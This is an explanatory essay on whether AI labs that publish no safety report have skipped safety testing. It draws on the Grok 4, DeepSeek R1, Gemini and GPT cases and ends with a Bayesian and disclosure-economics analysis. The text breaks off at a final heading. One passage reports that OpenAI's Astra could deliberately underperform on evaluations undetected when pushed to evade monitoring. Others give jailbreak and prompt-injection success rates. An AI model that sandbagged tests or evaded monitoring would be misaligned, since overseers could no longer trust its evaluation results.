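# Missing safety documentation versus missing safety testing in judging AI labs

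## Safety reports, safety tests and what a missing report can mean

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a safety report describing the model's safety tests and their results. Labs call these reports system cards, model cards or safety and preparedness reports. In July 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released its model Grok 4 without one. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival lab Anthropic, wrote that xAI had launched the model with no documentation of its safety testing, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote much the same (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*). Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that it was false to claim the company had run no dangerous capability evaluations, but he gave no results. xAI did not respond to questions about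 whether a report existed (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

Much of what Hendrycks, Marks and Barak said could be true at once, because a lab can run tests and document none of them. Hendrycks could be right about what xAI had done, and Marks and Barak about what it had published. Marks also combined the two issues, though, writing that Google and OpenAI at least did something to assess safety before release and documented their findings, and that xAI did not. Anyone judging a lab with a missing safety report has to ask whether the lab skipped the tests or ran them and published nothing.

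### What a safety report contains

Recent reports from the largest labs are long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, the model's capacity to speed up AI research, its handling of harmful requests, its conduct as an agent with tools, signs of deception, its possible welfare and, over some forty pages, ordinary capability benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds an account of how OpenAI secured the model during internal deployment, meaning use by the lab's own staff and systems. Nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI corrected the scores on a set of health tests it had misconfigured, and it recorded the correction in the report's change log. Nothing sets a minimum length or content for these reports. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, is seven pages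 long, excluding references.

A safety framework is a separate document in which a lab publishes its policy on which severe risks it tests for and how it will respond to given results. The lab writes one framework for all its models and revises it from time to time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared several frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they include evaluations meant to bring out a model's full capabilities, a schedule for running those evaluations, and conditions under which the lab would halt development or deployment.

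The framework sets capability thresholds, and the safety report records whether a particular model crosses them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold called CB-1 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold, CB-2, is for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop novel weapons. In the Opus 5 report, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, concludes that it does not cross CB-2, and lists the resulting protections.

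Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether a lab has kept to its framework. xAI's framework set a limit of 50% on a test of dishonesty, which measures how often a model under pressure to lie contradicts beliefs it expresses elsewhere. A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card gave a rate of 71.9%. The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* compares the two figures. xAI argued in the card that the model still posed a low risk, partly because people would use it for coding and not as a general assistant. Critics could find the discrepancy only because xAI had published both documents.

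### How labs test a model

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with severe harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or act harmfully by itself. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test asks questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. xAI tested Grok 4 on the questions that need no images. The model answered 60% of them correctly through the company's interface for developers and 71% in its web product, and xAI gives 22.1% as the score of human experts. As xAI notes, a high score shows that a model has knowledge someone could misuse. The resulting risk also depends on the safeguards against that misuse.

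The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do, through tools, prompts, computing time or the removal of refusals. A model that has learned to refuse questions about dangerous viruses would score close to zero on a virology test even if it knew the answers. xAI therefore removed its safeguards before testing Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, and it gave the model tools, such as the ability to run code, for a set of 40 hacking challenges. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and used one to test whether Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign by itself. When a report gives a low score without describing elicitation, it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out.

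In safeguard tests, developers leave a model's protections on and try to get past them. xAI wrote thousands of requests for help with serious crimes, translated them into several languages, and added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. It reports that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of these requests. OpenAI tested Astra more harshly in one respect. It let an automated attacker read the model's replies and adjust over several turns. If the attacker had fifty attempts, for example, OpenAI counted the defence as a success only if all fifty failed, whereas an average would barely show a single successful attack.

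An outside evaluation is one run by a government institute, a non-profit or a firm other than the lab. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Opus 5's ability to carry out attacks on simulated networks, although Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the Opus 5 report. An outside test carries more weight when the reader knows who ran it. In the Grok 4 card, xAI cites third-party testing for its claim that the model is worse at hacking than a human professional, but does not name the third party.

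### The possible meanings of a missing report

A lab can do any of this work without publishing it, so a missing report on release day doesn't show how much of the work the lab has done.

- The lab ran no dangerous capability evaluation.
- It ran a thin or partial one. Perhaps it tested for biology and left out cyberattacks, or tested the model with its refusals still on. Partial coverage occurs among labs that publish, too. xAI did not evaluate Grok 4 for radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic may omit costly studies for models that do not push the frontier, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task.
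- The lab tested only after release. Dates would settle this. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, the company states that it evaluated that model prior to release. Its card for Grok 4, a month older, has no such statement.
- It ran a full set of tests and never wrote them up for the public.
- The report is late. Google and OpenAI both released models in 2025 before the matching system cards, as Nolan notes. On the day itself an outsider cannot tell a late report from one that will never come.
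- The lab gave the results to a government or a customer and to nobody else.
- It published the results elsewhere, for instance in a journal article or on a web page. OpenAI has a web hub for evaluation results that it updates after launch, described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. OpenAI's hub supplements its system cards, but another lab could use such a page in place of one.

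Several of these can be true at once. For example, a lab might run a partial test, show it to a government before release and publish it two months later. Even a forty-page report can leave the same uncertainty as a missing one if it doesn't say whether the lab ran a given test. On nuclear weapons, xAI stated that it had not tested and gave its reasons, chiefly that governments restrict the relevant information and control the materials. Readers may disagree with that decision, but they don't have to guess what it was or why xAI made it.

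A lab can also publish a long report on weak tests. The question then is whether a test measures what its name suggests, which psychologists call construct validity. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* applies that question to an earlier Anthropic report. The critique credits Anthropic with testing conversations in which a simulated adversary escalates step by step, as well as single harmful requests, where the model avoided facilitating harm about 98% of the time. xAI uses a vaguer measure in its framework, promising that models with dangerous capabilities will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that xAI does not specify whether this includes jailbreaks. A model could meet the target on plain questions and still miss it by a wide margin when users try a known jailbreak.

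Even careful tests can understate a model's abilities if the model deliberately underperforms, and this problem has become more pressing with recent models. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra was acting on instruction, and OpenAI does not claim that it does this unprompted. Still, a published score is only as reliable as the test that produced it, and a reader who favors longer reports may rank a lab with many weak tests above one with a few strong ones.

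### The promises that made publication the norm

The expectation that labs publish safety reports rests on two sets of voluntary commitments. Seven companies made the first set to the Biden administration on 21 July 2023. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), treats testing and publishing separately. One commitment is to red-teaming, in which the company's own staff and outsiders attack a model to find its dangers. Another is to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, covering the safety evaluations the company ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on matters such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A company that failed to publish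 a report could therefore still have done the testing it promised.

The duty to report has two gaps. Companies need to disclose dangerous capability evaluations only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and the companies judge what is responsible. The commitments also apply only to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every later flagship model, but if it means the day of release, a model that merely matches its rivals needs no report.

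xAI did not join the White House commitments. It did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists sixteen signatories:

- from the White House group, all seven companies;
- Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

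The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more organisations joined later.

The Seoul signatories' most definite publication commitment was to release a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, to assess risks before deployment, and to be publicly transparent about how they did so. That transparency excludes disclosures that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Signatories should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) discusses this division between what goes to the public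 and what goes only to trusted actors.

The Seoul text does not mention a separate report for each model, or a deadline for one. Nolan reads it as committing xAI to disclose Grok 4's capabilities and to be transparent about its risk assessment. This seems fair, but xAI could have argued that a later or briefer disclosure would satisfy the commitment. On the wording alone, the missing report departed more clearly from industry custom than from anything xAI had signed. Both sets of promises are voluntary, though some jurisdictions, including California and the European Union, have since added legal duties.

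### Why the difference matters

Nobody, including the lab, knows how much risk an untested model carries. A lab that has tested its model can act on the results. xAI reports that it added filters for biological weapons to all of its Grok 4 products because the model had scored so highly in biology. A lab that had never run the virology questions would have lacked that reason to build the filters and had little idea which topics they should cover.

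If the lab ran the test but kept the result to itself, everyone else has to take its word. Governments cannot prepare for a capability they have not heard of, and customers cannot compare the model with its rivals. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model crossed one of the lab's own thresholds and was released anyway. Al-Sibai concludes from the Grok 4 affair that, without a model card, it does not matter much whether xAI tested. This is close to right about what outsiders can verify, but testing can still matter to the people the model might harm, because a private test can lead to a filter or a delayed launch.

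The remedies also differ. A lab that has not run safety tests needs to run them, which may take weeks and require outside experts. If it has already run them, it could publish most of what it has with little effort. If Hendrycks's reply was accurate, xAI had run tests, but the reply did not show how good they were. Marks had also wondered which evaluations the company had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

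## Models released without a safety report, and what came out later

xAI did eventually publish a safety report for Grok 4, and anyone can examine it for signs of when the company ran its tests. Several other models have followed the same course from launch to complaint to late report, and at least one never got a report. These cases allow a rough check on what a missing report turned out to mean, provided that the report really was missing.

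### Checking that a report is missing

Labs publish safety reports in several places, so checking only the launch announcement will miss some. Most labs link the report from the release page if it is ready. Some also keep a library of model cards, such as xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, where the company says it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. A technical report may have a safety chapter near the end. If people can download the model, the lab often puts a card in the code repository with the model files. When a lab publishes in a scientific journal, the safety results may be in the supplement, which is a separate file.

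The catalogue pages of cloud companies that resell models are also worth checking, because they can lead to a model card that the searcher would otherwise miss. Microsoft's catalogue page, *Grok 4.3*, refers readers to an xAI model card and mentions safety evaluations that Microsoft ran itself. Microsoft's tests are evidence about the model, but not about whether xAI tested it before release.

The searcher also has to decide what counts as a safety result. In 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed the model cards, launch notes and technical reports of 857 Chinese releases. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the firm required a figure or a substantive conclusion about a specific release, on a subject such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a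 company had trained or evaluated its models for safety. This rule seems sensible, because a lab can make such a statement about any model at any time.

A dated copy of any safety document that comes out later is worth saving, because the lab may change it. The first version of the Grok 4 card named the UK's AI Security Institute as the third party that had tested the model's hacking ability. A critic who compared versions found that xAI had removed the name by 22 August 2025 and left the card's "last updated" date at 20 August.

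The release date can be harder to determine than the report's date. A lab may give a model to selected customers, then open a "preview" or "experimental" version to more people, and later declare the model generally available. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and the model itself in July. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* page labels that model a "Preview" and gives its release date as 27 May 2026, which is the date for Google's platform and not necessarily the day xAI first offered it. For judging safety, the best date to use is the first day the general public could use the model, whatever the lab called it, because people can misuse a model before it is finished. Access for a few invited testers is different, since it may be part of the testing. Recording every date lets a reader who prefers general availability recalculate the gap between release and report.

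A lab may also reply that an earlier report covers the new model. California's AI transparency law gives one possible standard. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a large developer must publish a report before it deploys a "new or substantially modified" frontier model, so a minor update doesn't need a new report. SemiAnalysis was stricter and never applied a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions. That rule avoids guesswork, but a lab that tests its largest model thoroughly and releases six smaller versions on the same day will appear to have tested only one of seven models.

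One compromise is to accept an earlier model's report if the lab states in writing that it still applies, the new model is no more capable than the old one, and the lab has not given it new tools. A model that can browse the web or run code may succeed at tasks that the tested version failed. xAI was more cautious with Grok 4.1. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the model as an update and reports new results from largely the same tests used for Grok 4.

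### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the first detailed test results came with the card dated 20 August, six weeks later. In the meantime the public had Hendrycks's statement that the company had run dangerous capability evaluations. xAI itself discussed only some faults that had come to light after launch. As Nolan reports, users who asked the model for its surname could get "MechaHitler", because it searched the web and found a meme about an earlier version of Grok. If they asked its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes.

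xAI either had not asked these simple questions before launch or had not acted on the answers. But it could still have tested the model on viruses and hacking, as Hendrycks claimed it had.

Besides the virology questions, the card contains other tests of the kind he meant. xAI reports that Grok 4 found the errors in biological lab protocols 47% of the time through the developer interface, compared with 38.4% for human experts. It solved 43% of the hacking challenges without guidance. In a persuasion game where one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword, it won 12% of the time.

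None of these results has a date. xAI says the card describes its "current evaluation methodology" and covers the versions of Grok 4 "now available to our customers", meaning those available in August. The refusal results depend heavily on which version was tested, because xAI obtained its very low answer rates with a system prompt (a set of standing instructions to the model) that included its refusal policy. A company can quickly rewrite a system prompt, so these rates don't show how the July version behaved.

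xAI removed the safeguards for the dangerous capability evaluations, so the results would have been much the same in July as in August if the underlying model had not changed. The results are therefore equally compatible with Hendrycks's claim and with xAI having run the tests in early August, after a month of criticism.

xAI added filters because of the model's biology and chemistry scores. In July, according to Al-Sibai, Barak complained that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons. If xAI already had the scores at launch, either it had not yet installed the filters or they did not work well. This is further evidence against timely testing, but it is weak, because a lab can have the results and be slow to act on them.

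The Grok 4 card shows that the model had been tested by 20 August, but not whether this happened before release. In the Grok 4.1 card of November 2025, xAI refers to "pre-deployment safety testing largely similar to" the testing in the Grok 4 card. This could mean that the Grok 4 tests also took place before deployment, but the sentence is about Grok 4.1, and the similarity may lie only in the choice of tests.

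Figures for Grok 4 continued to appear long afterwards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares the newer model with Grok 4 on an automated audit, in which one AI system sets up scenarios that tempt another to misbehave. xAI built the audit on a tool published in 2026, so it almost certainly ran the audit on Grok 4 months after that model's launch. The card also gives Grok 4 a score of 55% on the virology test, while the 2025 card gave 60% and 71%. The 2025 figures covered only the questions without images, which may explain the difference, though xAI does not discuss it. A score in a lab's report does not show when the lab obtained it unless the lab gives a date.

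### Google and OpenAI in early 2025

In the months before Grok 4, press coverage of late and missing safety reports focused on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's Deep Research and GPT-4.1. The companies explained each case differently.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published a model card about three weeks later, in mid-April. When reporters asked about the delay, Google replied that it publishes cards when models become generally available, and that it had already run safety tests on this one. The experimental label is a poor reason to withhold safety information, because people could use the model just as they would a finished one. There is some reason to hold off on a final report while a model is still changing, but a short report labeled preliminary would have met that concern.

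OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, in early February 2025, at first only for subscribers on its most expensive plan. It published the system card in late February, as it extended access to more customers. OpenAI said in the card that it had carried out safety testing before the first launch. xAI made no such explicit claim for Grok 4, although outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the testing came first.

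OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and announced that it would not publish a separate system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model. This fits the narrower reading of the White House commitments, but it does not show what testing OpenAI had done. A lab might run its full set of dangerous capability evaluations on such a model, run a few to confirm that it is weaker than its predecessors, or infer that from ordinary benchmarks.

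When Marks contrasted Google and OpenAI with xAI, the two companies had already claimed to have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research before release. But Marks worked for a competitor, and he presumably based his confidence about what other labs had done on their public statements and habits. Hendrycks, as an adviser to xAI, was better placed to know what had happened inside the company, but he also had more reason to defend it. The real difference between the companies was that Google and OpenAI had documents they could cite by July, while xAI had none.

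### DeepSeek R1

Among the individual cases, DeepSeek had the longest gap between releasing a model and publishing a safety evaluation. The Chinese company released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 with a technical paper on how it had trained the model. It published a dedicated safety evaluation in September 2025, with the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*. Someone who checked only the launch page in January would still list R1 as a model with no safety results.

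Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that, according to DeepSeek's own technical papers, jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often against its model as against comparable ones from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek responded with a "risk control system", a layer of protection around the model. Lingua Sinica bypassed this system on DeepSeek's website with a simple, old technique, and doubts that it works well.

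Another problem with that answer is that DeepSeek had released R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could run a copy on their own machines without the company's protective layer. By September, people had been downloading the model for nearly eight months. A lab that reports late on a model only it hosts can still add safeguards for every user, but DeepSeek could not add them to the copies people had already downloaded.

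The *Nature* evaluation shows that DeepSeek had tested R1 by September 2025, but not that it had done so by January. Authors often add material to a paper during review, so the safety tests could date from any point in that process. Press reports from around the same time also described unpublished internal tests of DeepSeek's models for "frontier risks", which include some of the most serious dangers. Without scores, dates or a list of the models tested, outsiders cannot connect those tests to the release of R1.

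DeepSeek also states, in a public document on its models and their training, that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests and has internal systems for managing risk, Arab 48 reports. These general claims don't show what DeepSeek did for a particular model. Even specialists can give a lab credit too readily here. In July 2025, two months before the evaluation of R1 came out, Barak counted DeepSeek among the companies that customarily publish cards showing how they evaluated a model for safety, according to Al-Sibai. DeepSeek is unusually open about how it trains its models, and it is easy to mistake a detailed technical paper for a safety report.

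### Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5

xAI's record on publication improved after August 2025, but it continued to release models before their cards. Grok 4.20 was already available in the company's consumer apps when xAI dated its card 7 April 2026. This time xAI described the order of events. It had evaluated the model's safety throughout training, and it had given outside evaluators an early snapshot. They tested the model's refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and looked for deceptive and scheming behaviour.

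That is a fairly specific claim of testing before release, but it does not establish when the scores in the card were produced. xAI states that, unless noted otherwise, the results come from the final deployed version of the model, which a lab can test before or after release. The outside evaluators saw an earlier version, which may have differed from the final one. xAI does not name them or give their results separately.

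Some of the results would have mattered to customers during the gap. In testing, Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of openly malicious agent tasks, such as fraud and harassment, compared with 14% in the Grok 4 card. Prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material that the model reads, succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2%. The two cards may have used different test set-ups, but a business that had connected the new model to its email relying on the older card would still have had reason to reconsider.

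The gap between release and safety documentation was much shorter for Grok 4.5. SpaceX had bought xAI in February 2026, and the lab is now called SpaceXAI. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) puts the launch on 8 July. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, dates the public launch to 9 July, with access through the coding tool Cursor a day earlier, and reports that there was no model card and no safety benchmark. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, so a launch-day record of the model as undocumented was out of date within a week.

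The card is substantial. With its safeguards off, Grok 4.5 reproduced 80.4% of the known software vulnerabilities in one test. It scored 65.5% on the virology questions. When attacked with jailbreaks, it complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused. Again, SpaceXAI ran its tests on the final deployed version unless it states otherwise, and it does not say when it ran them.

A comparison with a rival model can sometimes show when a test was run, because a lab cannot test a competitor's model before it has access to it. SpaceXAI compares Grok 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of AI research tasks, but this doesn't show whether it ran the comparison before or after its own launch, because OpenAI had released its preview in June and made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. Six days is a short time to plan, run and write up so many tests, so at least some were probably finished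 before the launch. But many of them are automated benchmarks that a well-equipped lab can run quickly.

On 20 July SpaceXAI issued a revised card with the revision date on the cover. The original had ranked Grok 4.5 first in the vulnerability test and scored Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 0.0% because Opus had refused the tasks. For the revision, SpaceXAI used other labs' published figures, from tests run without safeguards where available. Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1%, and Grok 4.5 fell to third place behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

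The revision also seems to have introduced a mistake. It lowered Grok 4.5's score on a web research test from 85.3% to 38.4% and Opus 4.8's from 84.8% to 40.7%. The new figures match the two models' scores on an unrelated database test a page earlier, so somebody probably copied them into the wrong place. The error has no bearing on safety, but it is a reason to treat a hastily published card as a draft.

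### The count of Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis's count is useful because it isn't limited to cases that drew attention through complaints. The firm went through all the releases it could find from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. It found 857, dating from 2021 to 15 September 2026, including 116 research models.

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of the releases. Results for nine of these were available at or before launch, so the companies must have run the tests before release. Results for the other 22 became available only afterwards. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that fell short of a specific result.

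When these companies did publish a safety result, they published it after the model's launch in about seven cases out of ten, so a search on launch day would have missed it. But late publication was rare in absolute terms, and the great majority of the missing reports still have not appeared.

The percentages exaggerate how many important models lack results, because a minor variant counts as much as a flagship. Companies also name versions and sizes differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank them on safety, as Arab 48 notes. The firm also stressed that companies may have run tests privately. It gave no comparable figure for American labs, so the count cannot show that Chinese companies publish results less often than American ones counted the same way.

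Whether or not the small variants are counted, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public evaluations of dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, according to SemiAnalysis. The few releases that do have a safety result may therefore report only on toxic language or privacy, which doesn't help someone asking about weapons.

### OpenAI's disputed reports of 2026

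OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and the dispute is over what they omit. In its Frontier Governance Framework, issued in May 2026, the company had promised to assess each new model in four areas of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three in each. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra contain no tiers and no section for any of the four areas.

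The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, concluded that OpenAI had broken California law. OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied. It said that a second policy, its Preparedness Framework, was the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. The cards contain assessments under the Preparedness Framework, including one that puts Astra at the highest level for cyberattacks. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

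The Astra card's finding on deliberate underperformance is evidence about loss of control, though it appears under another heading, so it would be wrong to infer that OpenAI did no testing in this area. Outsiders don't know how serious OpenAI considers the risk. The company may have kept its judgment private or never made one.

A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, when critics accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own safety plan. Fortune (2026) quotes one critic who understood OpenAI to be saying that the criteria were ambiguous. The length of a report is little help in such disputes, because the reader has to compare its contents with the lab's framework item by item.

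### How the cases turned out

Apart from the Chinese count, this section covers nine models from four companies. Journalists and rival researchers noticed them because the labs were prominent or the models had misbehaved, and none comes from Mistral or from Google's 2026 releases. The sample is too small and selective for estimating how often labs test without publishing.

None of the nine models was confirmed to be untested, but this is weak evidence that all of them were tested. A lab that ran its tests on time can show this by publishing dated results, while a lab that ran none has nothing to publish and little reason to admit it, so its models will tend to remain among the unknown cases.

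The table groups the cases by what is known about when the tests were run. For the three named models in the first group, the evidence is the lab's own statement. DeepSeek R1 may also be among the 22 Chinese releases with late results.

| Outcome | Model or group | First public release | Safety report | Evidence on timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested before release | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | Google's statement during the gap |
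| Tested before release | Deep Research | Early February 2025 | Late February 2025 | OpenAI's statement in the card |
| Tested before release | Grok 4.20 | Before 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | xAI's statement in the card; individual scores undated |
| Tested before release | 9 Chinese releases | 2021 to September 2026 | At or before launch | Results available by launch |
| Tested at an unknown date | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | No test dates; testing certain only by August |
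| Tested at an unknown date | DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | September 2025 | Testing certain only by September |
| Tested at an unknown date | Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | No test dates |
| Tested at an unknown date | 22 Chinese releases | 2021 to September 2026 | After launch | Results not available by launch |
| Still unknown | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No separate system card | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
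| Still unknown | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, loss-of-control assessment only | July and September 2026 | System cards without this assessment | Some related tests in the Astra card |
| Still unknown | 813 Chinese releases | 2021 to September 2026 | None found | Private testing possible |

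## How far a missing report should change an estimate that testing was done

Outsiders still don't know whether OpenAI ran its dangerous capability evaluations on GPT-4.1, or what testing, if any, most of the Chinese releases underwent. Anyone judging these labs now can only estimate the probability that they tested. A missing report should usually lower that estimate, and Bayes' rule gives the amount.

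### Bayes' rule and two invented labs

The calculation needs three numbers. One is the prior, the probability of testing that a person would have given before looking for a report. The others are how often a report is missing when the lab did test, and how often it is missing when the lab did not. Write T for "the lab tested the model before release", N for "it did not", and M for "the report is missing". The vertical bar means "given that". Then:

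P(T | M) = P(M | T) × P(T) / [P(M | T) × P(T) + P(M | N) × P(N)]

The numerator is the probability that the lab tested but published nothing. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the lab neither tested nor published. The result is the share of missing reports that belong to tested models.

Two hypothetical labs each release 100 models and test 80 of them, so the prior probability that a given model was tested is 80%. Of each lab's 20 untested models, 19 (95%) have no report. The other might have a "safety report" that contains only ordinary capability benchmarks.

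Lab A publishes no report for 15% of the models it tests, or 12 of 80. Another 19 models have no report because they were never tested, so Lab A tested 12 of the 31 models without a report, or 39%. Lab B publishes no report for 90% of the models it tests, or 72 of 80. With the same number of untested models, it tested 72 of the 91 without a report, or 79%. A missing report therefore halves the estimate that Lab A tested a model but hardly changes the estimate for Lab B.

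The calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a missing report if the lab tested, divided by its probability if the lab did not. It is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, for Lab A and 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, for Lab B. A ratio near 1, like Lab B's, means that a missing report barely changes the estimate. Multiplying the prior odds of testing, 4 to 1, by each ratio gives 0.63 to 1 for Lab A and 3.8 to 1 for Lab B, which are the same 39% and 79%.

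The prior matters too, as the same two labs show with different starting points:

| Prior probability of testing | Lab A, after a missing report | Lab B, after a missing report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 49% |
| 80% | 39% | 79% |
| 95% | 75% | 95% |

How much a missing report should change the estimate therefore depends mainly on how often the lab publishes. Lab B's 79% is the 80% prior, barely reduced, so it shouldn't count in the lab's favor. A lab that rarely publishes also gives outsiders few grounds for a prior that high.

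Counting past reports does not solve this problem. Lab B publishes a report for only 9 of its 100 models. A third lab that tested 5% of its models, and published after testing as reliably as Lab A, would also publish 9 reports per 100 models. For that lab, a missing report would leave less than a 1% chance that it had tested. The same count could therefore come from a lab that tests diligently but rarely publishes or from one that rarely tests, and only evidence from outside the reports, such as testimony from staff or testers, can distinguish them. SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases has this limitation.

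The estimate also depends on when one searches for the report. Suppose Lab A is often late, and half of its tested models have no report on launch day. A missing report that day lowers the estimate only from 80% to 68%. If 15% of its tested models still have no report after three months, a report still missing then should lower the estimate to 39%. Many of the known reports came out weeks after release, so a harsh judgment on launch day is usually premature.

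### Why silence can suggest a bad result

Bayes' rule uses Lab A's 15% and Lab B's 90% as inputs and doesn't explain them. Economists have tried to explain where such figures come from, because sellers in many markets know more about their products than buyers do and can choose what to reveal. In their theories, whether a seller publishes depends on what it found.

Suppose every lab has tested its model and has a result between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most reassuring and all values are equally likely. A lab can hide its result but cannot lie about it. Outsiders assume that a silent lab has the average result of all silent labs.

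If every lab hid its result, outsiders would assume each result was 0.5. Any lab above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. Once those labs had published, only labs between 0 and 0.5 would be silent, and outsiders would lower their assumption to 0.25. Labs above 0.25 would then publish, the assumption would drop to 0.125, and so on, until only a lab with the worst possible result had no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the field by Dranove and Jin (2010), credits the result to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

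If unravelling worked among AI labs, a missing report would mean a terrible result. But unravelling often fails in ordinary markets. Dranove and Jin observe that highly ranked hospitals tend to advertise their rankings while average ones keep quiet, and that restaurants have usually not shown customers their hygiene reports until regulation required it. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the theory, several of them strong. For example, sellers must know their own quality, publishing must be free, and buyers must draw the right conclusion from silence.

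Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when publishing is costly, firms withhold results below some threshold. If labs' results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and labs below a level t stay silent, outsiders assume t/2 for them. If publishing costs c on the same scale, a lab exactly at t is indifferent when t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the worst fifth of labs stay silent, and with a cost of 0.25, the worst half do. In his 2001 survey, *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia emphasizes that this happens even though investors correctly presume that withheld information is less favourable. A firm with a mediocre result accepts the suspicion because publishing would cost it more.

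Verrecchia considers the loss of proprietary information the most compelling cost of disclosure. This cost can fall over time, which is one possible explanation for late reports. At launch, a lab might withhold details that would help a competitor, then release them once the competitor has caught up. But every firm in this model has information it could disclose, so the model can't help determine whether a lab that published no report did any testing.

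### When outsiders cannot tell whether a result exists

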